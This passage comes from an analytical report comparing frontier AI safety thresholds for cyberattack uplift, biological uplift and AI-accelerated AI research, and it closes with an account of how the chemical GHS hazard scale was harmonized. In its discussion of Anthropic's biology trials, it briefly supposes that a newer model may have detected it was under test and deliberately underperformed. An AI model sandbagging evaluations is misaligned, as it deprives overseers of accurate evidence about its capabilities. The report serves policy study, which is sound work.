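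The fixed budget matters because models complete more of the attack when they can process more text, and the institute saw no sign of this leveling off at up to 100 million tokens. Without a fixed budget, a company could stay below the floor by giving the model fewer tokens in testing. Even with one, a model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who pays for more.

Under the paper's statistical rule, one lucky attempt could trigger the floor, which the rule is meant to prevent. The floor would apply when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, but with the type of interval the paper uses, that happens whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval from about 0.3% to 45%. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would fix this, since a model would then need two successes in ten, but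 the choice of 1% would need to be justified.

A model that can do the task may also fail every attempt by chance. If its true completion rate is 10%, it has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. With fifty attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%, so the number of attempts largely determines how strict the floor is.

Anterola and colleagues also argue that models first completed the network when OpenAI and the UK institute independently saw an important change. The evidence from OpenAI is weaker than they suggest, because the company had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, and that model never completed the network. The proposed common floor is therefore looser than the OpenAI tier it is supposed to resemble, though this doesn't undermine the proposal, since a common floor allows stricter thresholds.

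The floor would have applied to both April models, including the one whose developer had no cyber threshold in its main policy. It wouldn't distinguish them from each other or from stronger models. For that, the paper sketches higher levels for models that find software flaws on their own and for models that can break into hardened targets from start to finish. For the first level, it suggests a test with 1,507 real software flaws, on which the best result was about 20%, but it gives no cutoff.

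### Do the dollar figures hold up?

The authors chose nearly all the inputs themselves. They call the figures illustrative and say nobody should use them for release decisions. Their main defense is that the finding on public access holds despite large errors. Even if the estimated number of extra attacks were 60 times too high, the total would still be above $1 billion.

The 60% success rate for skilled groups is an especially doubtful input. It comes from a test in which nobody defended the network. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimated harm from skilled groups from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

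Another assumption, that existing criminals get no help from the model, probably makes the estimate too low. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing criminals' success rates rose as well, ransomware against large companies would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion, and the total would be about $164 billion. The paper also bases the number of extra attacks on the number of current attackers, but one person with an autonomous model might launch far more.

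The calculation omits defensive uses, although a model that finds flaws can also help fix them. The Frontier Model Forum says companies must consider defenders when they set cyber thresholds and choose safeguards. Anterola and colleagues accept that leaving out defense inflates their total, particularly for the common crimes where they think defensive AI is most mature. They recalculated the total, assuming that defense cancels out different amounts of that harm.

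| Share of added harm from common crimes that defenders cancel | Total added harm a year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

Even the last figure is far above $1 billion. But nearly all of it comes from the skilled groups, so it depends on the doubtful 60%. If defenders cancel all the harm from common crimes, skilled groups succeed 8.4% of the time, and the true baseline is $100 billion, the total falls to about $0.55 billion, below the benchmark. Because this takes all three changes together, the conclusion about public access is fairly robust, though less so than checking one assumption at a time implies.

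Real-world data couldn't soon show whether this estimate is right. An extra $67.9 billion is about 14% of the baseline, and the baseline's confidence interval spans a factor of ten, so the global total wouldn't reveal whether cybercrime had risen by that much. Detailed records from insurers and victims of particular crimes would be more useful.

A panel of experts would improve on the authors' guesses, but experts also disagreed a lot in Murray and colleagues' cyber study. Of the 43 specialists approached, nine agreed to take part. They estimated one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and AI models simulating experts estimated the rest. For the ransomware scenario, which both groups judged, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm than the models did, in places more than ten times larger. The humans disagreed with each other more about quantities,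 such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

There is also no agreed method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art, even though the EU's code of practice tells signatories to use state-of-the-art methods. It compares Murray's approach with one that sets thresholds using a Bayesian network, which models how some events change the probability of others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies such networks to cyber risk. These networks could help with a weakness in Anterola's sum, which treats the pathways as separate even though a password stolen in one crime may be used to start another. However, experts have to supply many more estimates. Until companies settle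 on one method, their estimates may not be comparable even if they are all in dollars.

A common unit also doesn't settle the old argument over baselines. The calculation compares a world with the model to a world without AI. If Larch and Alder released equally capable models, it would attribute the same $67.9 billion in expected harm to each, even though criminals who already had one model might gain little from the other. Using existing models as the baseline would attribute nearly all of the harm to whichever company released first.

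### A yearly total and a single disaster

The $1 billion benchmark has another problem. SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for all incidents in a year and includes costs the law doesn't count, such as spending on defense. Anterola and colleagues reply that they use $1 billion only as a reference point for scale. They don't argue that any one attack would reach it, and they note that most of their total comes from small crimes.

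Only two of the ten pathways, the state-level ones, average more than $1 billion in harm per successful attack. With the paper's inputs, public access would add about 0.0026 successful attacks a year on those two pathways, or about one every 380 years. The same model therefore looks intolerable if judged by its total yearly harm, but almost harmless if judged by how often it would cause a billion-dollar disaster.

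An average doesn't show how severe the worst cases could be. In Murray and colleagues' baseline, attacks on software suppliers cost $500 million on average, so some would cost much more than $1 billion. They expect a few extreme attacks to cause much of the damage, and point out that experts find these hard to account for when estimating an average. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. For comparison with SB 53, that would be the yearly probability that a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage.

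A large yearly total of losses is not necessarily a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than the survey's catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, and compared them to earthquakes, which people prepare for and rebuild after. A sum of expected dollar losses does not distinguish harm spread over millions of victims, which may call for better policing and insurance, from a single attack on a power grid, which may justify withholding a model.

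### Why there is no biological floor

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in deaths and injuries. They could have converted these into dollars using the value that governments place on preventing a death, but that would have added another number to dispute. Using different units is not necessarily a flaw, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk management calls for comparable scales but not for a single value. Anterola and colleagues do not calculate a total in either unit, because they assign no values to the number of attempts or the harm from each.

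The companies' lower biological thresholds are roughly similar on paper. The obstacle is that no biological test has all three strengths of the simulated network, which still separated models in July 2026, had results for several companies' models and covered an attack from beginning to end.

| Evidence | Does it still separate models? | Do several companies use it? | Does it cover the whole process? |
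|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes. The best models score about 52%, and experts about 22% | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's long-form questions | No. Models are near the maximum | No, but an outside firm helped to build it | No |
| Anthropic's trials with people | Not a scored test in the usual sense | No | Nearly, but only in a laboratory |

A high score on the virology test shows that models outperform experts on difficult questions, but it can't replace the missing evidence, because a person with excellent advice might still be unable to do the practical work. The chance of success depends heavily on whichever part remains hardest, which current tests measure least well. Anterola and colleagues warn that the difficulty of the practical work may offer less protection as AI tools and laboratory automation improve, so they treat it as something to monitor.

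Studies of people using AI models measure the risk of misuse more directly, but their results are hard to interpret. In 2024, RAND compared teams using an AI model and the internet with teams using only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. Anthropic later found that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

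Chance could explain both the rise and the fall in that series, because the trials were small and the figures came without confidence intervals. A newer model may also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability. Outsiders can't repeat the trials to check.

The other obstacle is that sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times to establish a reliable rate of attempts, chance of success or typical number of victims. Experts can estimate all three carefully, but no one can check their estimates against events. With cybercrime, analysts can eventually correct a bad estimate because there is a record of losses.

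Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk so far. If thirty years pass without a certain kind of attack, for example, the true rate is unlikely to be above one every ten years, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. But if such an attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll could still be anywhere from almost zero to 1,000 deaths a year. That range is too wide for setting a threshold, and it doesn't show how a new model would change the rate.

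Anterola and colleagues therefore describe how a floor would work if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much a model helps with each of the hardest parts of the process, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success. The rule would be cautious because a model could cross the floor even if most of the simulated results were below a doubling. Greater uncertainty would also tend to make the rule stricter, which would give companies a reason to pay for better evidence.

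Nobody has estimates for those hardest parts. Several groups have run studies with some of the necessary features, but none has combined a clear baseline, a complete process, separate estimates for each part and a method that companies share. FAR.AI, a research organization, leads a consortium working on this in connection with the EU AI Act, and SaferAI is responsible for the consortium's risk modeling.

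Even a finished common floor would leave a gap between company policy and law. The paper designs the floor for attacks with mass casualties because the companies' thresholds describe such attacks. Under California's SB 53, an attack that killed 51 people could count as a catastrophe, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under that law and still be below the common floor.

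## Can thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research be compared?

AI that does AI research is dangerous mainly because it could greatly speed up AI progress. New models might then become good at hacking or biology before defenders had caught up with the old ones, and developers might understand each new model less well. Analysts can multiply attempts by success rates for ransomware, but they have no such figures for this speedup because it has no precedent.

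Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the speed of progress in this domain instead of expected harm. They propose a common floor that applies when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. They consider this floor usable now and compatible with the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. But when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, the published estimates of its speed of progress were all below five times the trend.

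### Three descriptions of acceleration

| Framework | How fast | Compared with | For how long | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Double the rate, observed or expected | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and the fastest extended rate it has seen without it | Two years of progress in one | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
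| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | "Historical rates" | Not stated | Developers have used the model to accelerate AI development |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies that the step would take about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. But a company has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a generation. Google DeepMind gives no number, so almost any minimum fits its wording.

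Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress in terms of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If their product grows ninefold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Readers of version 3.0 could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in model capabilities. The difference matters because doubling research effort may not double progress.

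The July revision also clarified that AI can double the rate of progress compared with a world without it and still not meet Anthropic's threshold. Suppose Larch's other sources of improvement were running out, and its progress would have fallen by half without AI, but AI tools kept the rate steady. Larch would not meet the threshold, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady rate is not good evidence of that.

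Anterola and colleagues worked from version 3.2, which had a looser test than version 3.4. It didn't require a comparison with the fastest earlier rate, and further acceleration only had to be possible, whereas under version 3.4 it has to seem likely.

### Are two times and five times equivalent?

Anterola and colleagues argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress. At twice the normal rate for a year, a company makes two years of progress, which is one more than usual:

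(2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 extra year.

At five times the normal rate for m months, the gain is

(5 − 1) × m/12 years = m/3 extra years.

The two are equal when m is 3, meaning "several months" is three months, and both companies have the same normal rate of progress. This holds whether capabilities grow by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two extra years of progress.

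But equal totals don't make the thresholds equivalent, because one can be met without the other. The table shows four ways Larch's progress might speed up over a year.

| Larch's rate of progress | Extra progress | Two years of progress in one? | Five times the trend for three months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice normal all year | 1 year | Yes | No |
| Four times normal all year | 3 years | Yes | No |
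| Five times normal for three months, then normal | 1 year | Yes | Yes |
| Five times normal for two months, then normal | 8 months | No | No |

Steady progress at twice the normal rate meets Anthropic's rate condition but doesn't reach the proposed floor, however long it lasts. At four times the normal rate, Larch would gain three times the extra progress the calculation requires and still be below the floor.

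Five times the trend could still serve as a common floor, since Anthropic could keep its stricter threshold. But the derivation overstates how close the companies are. If Larch and Alder both adopted only this floor, they could go through years of doubled progress without having to add any safeguards.

A floor based on extra progress would follow the derivation more closely. It could apply once a company had gained one extra year of progress within any twelve months, whether through a steady doubling of the pace or a short burst of faster progress.

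### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues propose measuring progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, created by the research organization Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so not every model has to take every test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones.

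The rate of progress is the gain in score between two models divided by the time between their releases. Anterola and colleagues require a gap of at least three months so that one quick release can't trigger the floor. Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6, so they compared it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5.

| Period | Change in score | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
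| Test: Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

Mythos Preview's ratio is 43.6 ÷ 16.4, or about 2.66, which is below the floor of five but above Anthropic's factor of two. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 raises the ratio to 3.29. To reach the floor, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 instead of 161.

A ratio above two isn't enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, which also sets conditions on the cause of the acceleration and on its future. The period was also only 134 days. In that time, the company made about seven months more progress than it would have at the baseline rate, less than the full extra year used in the derivation.

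The ratio is also imprecise. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a published chart. They recommend fitting a trend to many models, but they calculated each rate in this example from only two. According to *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, Anthropic itself found that the trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on when the faster period was taken to begin. That range includes two, so the data could not show whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled.

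### Choosing the index and the baseline

The choice of baseline could change the result even if the floor is five times the trend. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, quotes Epoch AI's finding that the rate of improvement on Epoch's public index nearly doubled in 2024. The baseline for Mythos Preview starts in March 2024, so it may mostly reflect the faster period. If Anthropic's index followed the same pattern, a baseline from before the change would be about 8 points a year, and Mythos Preview would be at about 5.3 times that trend, above the floor.

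Anterola and colleagues allow a baseline of either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, but the years must be fixed. If the baseline moved, steady acceleration would keep raising the trend, and a company might never exceed it by enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic's latest wording requires the baseline to be the fastest extended period without significant AI help, which should rule out a slow early period.

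Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Suppose Larch's models can complete one-hour tasks, then two-, four- and eight-hour tasks, at six-month intervals. Progress is steady if each doubling counts as one step, but it accelerates if each additional hour does. This is a problem for Anterola and colleagues' argument that an index needs to capture only how fast capabilities change, because the measured rate depends on what counts as a step. A shared index would at least distort every company's result in the same way.

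Measured acceleration also depends on the mix of tests. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much in other work.

The proposed floor also counts only acceleration that has already happened. Mythos Preview's gain over earlier models came from research done before the model was available to help, so any acceleration it caused would appear only in later models. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because it makes the floor conservative. Anthropic's threshold can apply sooner because it also counts expected acceleration.

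Release dates cause a further delay, and companies control them. If Anthropic had released the same model sixty days later, its ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to 1.84 without any change in its research. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, and suggest outside auditors may need to check it.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

A company can also make faster progress by hiring more people or buying more chips, so Anthropic's threshold requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The proposed floor refers to "a model causing" progress, but its formula measures only speed. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks rose unusually fast and whether the company used more compute. They also argue that rapid progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever the cause,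 since hacking and biological risks would grow faster either way. This is a sensible argument for a general speed limit, but the threshold would then cover progress of any kind, not just progress from automated research.

The 2024 acceleration shows why the cause matters. Popst argues that the acceleration came at least 18 months before coding tools began to help researchers, and suggests that later gains could be temporary because companies were rapidly expanding expensive training methods from a very low base.

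Measures of how much AI helps staff don't settle the question. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that this would more than double a researcher's effective output if the code were as good and as concise as before. But as Anthropic recognizes in its own definition, increasing researchers' output doesn't necessarily speed up model progress by the same amount.

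Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey whose problems included its sample size and framing. METR also found that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

### METR's assessments in November 2026

Anthropic then gave METR much more information. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

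On November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) largely accepts this but attributes some of the increase to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier.

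Several estimates were so close to two that small choices could change the verdict. They don't all use the same data or baseline.

| Estimate | Progress compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues, for Mythos Preview | 2.66 |
| Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| An indicator in Anthropic's private risk report of August 2026, as calculated by METR | 1.97 |
| A Claude Haiku system card, according to Mowshowitz | About 1.7 |
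| The same estimate with newer internal models added | About 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

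System cards were less alarming. In September, Anthropic assessed the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low and judged the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. This is consistent with METR's findings, since AI can speed up a research team long before it can replace its members.

By early November, Anthropic had written in a share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Later in November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

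The proposed floor would not have applied, because even the top of METR's range is well below five. This case, the most useful real one so far, shows that a company might spend months or years with AI substantially accelerating its research before the floor applied.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a company had reached either threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Evidence that could show why progress accelerated may also help competitors speed up their own research. An auditor with confidential access can review such evidence, but the public then has to trust the auditor's judgment.

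METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered publicly available models. It updated METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in the original version, and that the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Anterola and colleagues had rejected this measure as an alternative to the Epoch index because the best models could already do nearly all the tasks. The update adds longer tasks, which should extend its usefulness somewhat.

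It also includes work that depends more on judgment, at which the models did worse. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's threshold refers to capabilities in aggregate, whereas METR's estimate of a doubling covers well-specified tasks. An assessor who gave more weight to judgment could therefore accept METR's estimate and still conclude that overall progress had not doubled.

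## How did chemical regulators agree on one hazard scale?

Chemical regulators also used conflicting hazard scales, so the warning on a chemical depended on the country and on who would handle it. After more than a decade of talks, they produced a common scale, the Globally Harmonized System (GHS).

Suppose a company makes a powder that is poisonous to swallow. Toxicologists often measure this danger by the LD50, the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) that kills half of a group of test animals. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison. If the powder's LD50 in rats is 257 mg/kg, giving a group of 300-gram rats about 77 milligrams each would kill half of them.

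In *The Globally Harmonized System for Classification & Labeling of Chemicals (GHS)*, Sullivan lists the cut-offs that North American and European regulators used before the change. The table applies them to the powder.

| Older system | Band that would include 257 mg/kg | Verdict on the powder |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | Above 50, up to 500 | Toxic |
| Canadian workplaces | Above 50, up to 500 | Toxic |
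| European Union | Above 200, up to 2,000 | Harmful |
| US pesticides | Above 50, up to 500 | "May be fatal if swallowed" |
| US consumer products | Above 50, up to 5,000 | "Harmful if swallowed" |
| US transport | None, because the last band for solids stopped at 200 | Not classed as toxic |

Within the United States alone, the powder could require a warning of death as a pesticide and a much milder one as a household product, and a trucking company could transport it without treating it as a poison. The transport rules would have treated a liquid with the same LD50 as a poison, because their last band for liquids went up to 500.

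Some differences between the systems had a purpose. Transport regulators, for example, concentrated on fires, explosions and sudden poisoning, and left out the effects of long exposure because they didn't expect transport to cause it. The EU called a substance toxic up to 200 mg/kg and Canada up to 500, which is harder to explain because both were describing the same effect.

The differences were also expensive to track. *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, reports that some multinational companies estimated that their products faced more than 100 different rules on hazard warnings. Many other countries had no system, partly because one is so complicated to develop and maintain.

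### From Rio to the eleventh edition

United Nations experts on the transport of dangerous goods had already largely harmonized the criteria for physical hazards and sudden poisoning, but only for transport. In 1990, the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a convention that called for labels and safety information on hazardous chemicals in workplaces. The ILO then studied how much work it would take to create a system for all sectors.

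The political mandate came from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments agreed that a harmonized system of classification and labels "should be available, if feasible, by the year 2000."

The ILO had concluded that a global system would have to reconcile four major existing ones: the US rules, the Canadian rules, the EU's directives and the UN's transport recommendations. No single organization had expertise in everything these systems covered, so a coordinating group divided the technical work among three.

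| Organization | Its part of the work | Why it was suited to this |
|---|---|---|
| UN transport experts, with the ILO | Physical hazards, such as explosions and fires | They already had criteria that many countries used |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Health and environmental hazards, and mixtures | It had developed guidelines for testing chemicals |
| ILO | Labels and safety data sheets | It had long experience with both |

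The coordinating group included representatives of governments, industry and workers, and it made decisions by consensus. According to *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from the UN training institute UNITAR, a new UN sub-committee adopted the finished system in December 2002 and the UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed it in July 2003. The *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), which brought the GHS into EU law, states that the criteria took 12 years to develop.

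The sub-committee still meets twice a year in Geneva, and the UN publishes a new edition about every two years. The third edition, in 2009, added a class for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*, by the chemicals consultancy CIRS, reports that the eleventh edition appeared online on September 12, 2025. That edition added global warming potential, which compares the heat a substance traps with the heat trapped by a reference gas, usually carbon dioxide. By July 2026 the sub-committee had draft amendments for a twelfth edition, according to CIRS.

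These revisions keep the criteria up to date, but a new edition doesn't change any country's law. A government that wrote an older edition into its rules has to amend those rules to adopt the new one.

### What the negotiators agreed first

The negotiators settled some principles early on. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), the tenth edition of the system's official text, lists ten of them. The first was that harmonization should not reduce the protection of workers, consumers, the public or the environment. This ruled out the easy compromise of adopting the weakest existing rule everywhere. Even a compromise halfway between two rules could lower protection in the stricter country.

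Another principle was that all the existing systems would have to change, and that there would be time for a transition. This probably made agreement easier, because no government could expect the others to adopt its system unchanged. OSHA expected that it and the US Environmental Protection Agency would have to require hazard symbols on labels. Canada and the EU would have to replace the symbols they already used. OSHA, Canada and the EU would all need new criteria for acute toxicity, the harm from a single dose or a short exposure, and the transport rules would need some new cut-offs.

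The negotiators also agreed to accept valid test data from the older systems. Without this rule, companies might have had to retest thousands of chemicals, which would have been expensive and used many animals. For health and environmental hazards, the GHS allows any scientifically sound test that meets international standards, as well as evidence from human cases. For some physical hazards, such as explosiveness, the criteria depend on particular tests.

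Other principles required labels that workers and consumers could understand, and allowed companies to protect confidential business information as long as this did not compromise safety.

### From test data to a label

Manufacturers usually classify their own chemicals. They collect the available data, review them for signs of each hazard, and compare the results with the GHS criteria. No international authority approves the classifications or keeps an official list of them, although some countries keep their own. Two manufacturers that rely on different studies could therefore classify the same substance differently.

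The criteria first sort hazards into classes, or types of danger. UNITAR's *The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a set of training slides, lists 17 classes of physical hazard, 10 of health hazard and 2 of environmental hazard. A liquid fuel, for example, might belong to the classes for flammable liquids, skin irritation and harm to aquatic life at once.

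Most hazard classes are divided into categories, and Category 1 is the most serious. The criteria differ between classes. Poisons are categorized by the dose that kills, and carcinogens by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. A Category 1 carcinogen is therefore not necessarily more potent than a Category 2 one, and Category 1 for skin damage is not as dangerous as Category 1 for poisoning. The GHS does not combine a chemical's hazards into one overall grade.

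The class and category then determine most of the label. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* describes its main elements:

- The signal word is "Danger" for more severe hazards and "Warning" for less severe ones.
- The pictogram is a symbol in a red diamond, such as a flame or a skull and crossbones.
- The hazard statement is a fixed phrase, such as "Toxic if swallowed."
- Precautionary statements recommend ways to prevent harm or respond to it, such as washing hands after use.

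For workplaces, the manufacturer also prepares a safety data sheet, which has 16 sections in a fixed order. First aid is in section 4 and firefighting in section 5, so an emergency worker can find them quickly on any company's sheet. Later sections cover matters such as toxicity tests, disposal and transport.

### The scale for poisons

The GHS has five categories for acute toxicity by mouth.

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Pictogram | Signal word | Hazard statement |
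|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

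The powder, at 257 mg/kg, is in Category 3. A country that uses this category has to label substances in it as toxic, whether solid or liquid.

Four of the five cut-offs match numbers in Sullivan's list of older systems. The transport rules used 5, North American workplace rules used 50, the EU used 2,000, and US pesticide and consumer rules used 5,000. The fifth, 300, lies between the limits of 200 and 500 that the EU and Canada had used for "toxic". It presumably came from Japan's rules. According to the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2017), a slide presentation on the system's history, the negotiators found a compromise cut-off for acute toxicity there, even though Japan's system was not one of the four major ones.

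A compromise on this cut-off seems hard to reconcile with the principle that protection should not fall. Comparing the old and new classifications of several substances helps to assess this conflict.

| Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Old US workplace rules | Old EU rules | GHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Highly toxic | Toxic | Category 2, fatal |
| 257 | Toxic | Harmful | Category 3, toxic |
| 400 | Toxic | Harmful | Category 4, harmful |
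| 1,000 | Outside the toxic bands | Harmful | Category 4, harmful |
| 3,000 | Outside the toxic bands | Outside the bands | Category 5, may be harmful |

Every row is at least as strict as before for the EU. In US workplaces, the warning for a substance at 400 mg/kg changed from "toxic" to the milder "harmful". But the old US workplace rules had let manufacturers choose their own label wording and had no band for a substance at 1,000 mg/kg. The GHS standardized the wording and extended the scale to cover that substance. Protection arguably rose overall, but only if one weighs the wider coverage against the milder word.

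On any scale with cut-offs, small differences can matter more than large ones. A substance at 299 mg/kg gets the same label as one at 51, which is almost six times as poisonous, but a different label from one at 301. Categories 1 and 2 have the same label for swallowing, so a worker can't tell them apart from the label alone. The distinction matters more in transport, where the most toxic substances need stronger packaging.

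Category 5 is for substances of fairly low toxicity that could still endanger vulnerable people in some circumstances. It is the category regulators are most likely to consider unnecessary.

### What happens when a company dilutes the powder?

Most chemical products are mixtures, and testing every recipe on animals would be slow and cruel. If a company has no test data for a mixture and can't draw on tests of a similar one, it can estimate the acute toxicity from the ingredients. The GHS formula is

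100 ÷ ATE(mixture) = C₁ ÷ ATE₁ + C₂ ÷ ATE₂ + …

C is the percentage of each ingredient in the product. ATE is the ingredient's acute toxicity estimate, usually its LD50 if the company knows it. Ingredients that are not acutely toxic, such as water, add nothing to the sum.

Suppose the company sells a cleaning product that is 40% powder and 60% harmless filler. The right side of the formula is 40 ÷ 257, or about 0.156, so the estimate for the product is

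100 ÷ (40 ÷ 257) ≈ 643 mg/kg.

This is in Category 4. The skull and crossbones becomes an exclamation mark, and "Danger" becomes "Warning". Further dilution changes the label again.

| Powder in the product | Estimated LD50 (mg/kg) | GHS category |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 257 | 3 |
| 40% | 643 | 4 |
| 10% | 2,570 | 5 |
| 5% | 5,140 | None |

The product leaves Category 3 once the powder makes up less than about 86% of it. But a small amount of a strong poison can offset a lot of filler. If the product were 40% powder and 10% an ingredient with an LD50 of 20 mg/kg, with filler making up the rest, the sum would be 40 ÷ 257 + 10 ÷ 20, or about 0.656. The estimate would fall to about 153 mg/kg, and the product would return to Category 3.

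The result also depends on how much the company knows. If it bought the powder from a supplier that disclosed only "Category 3", it would have to use the standard value for that category, which is 100 mg/kg for a poison taken by mouth (United Nations, 2017). The estimate for the 40% product would then be 250 mg/kg, so it would stay in Category 3. A company that knew the exact LD50 would give the same product a milder label, so companies have a reason to ask their suppliers for better data.

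The formula assumes that the ingredients' effects add together. It would understate the danger if two ingredients made each other more poisonous, so a test of the actual mixture is better evidence when one exists.

### Building blocks

Countries don't have to adopt the whole GHS. Each hazard class is a building block, and so is each category within a class, so a government can choose which ones to use and where. The UN limits this choice with a few rules:

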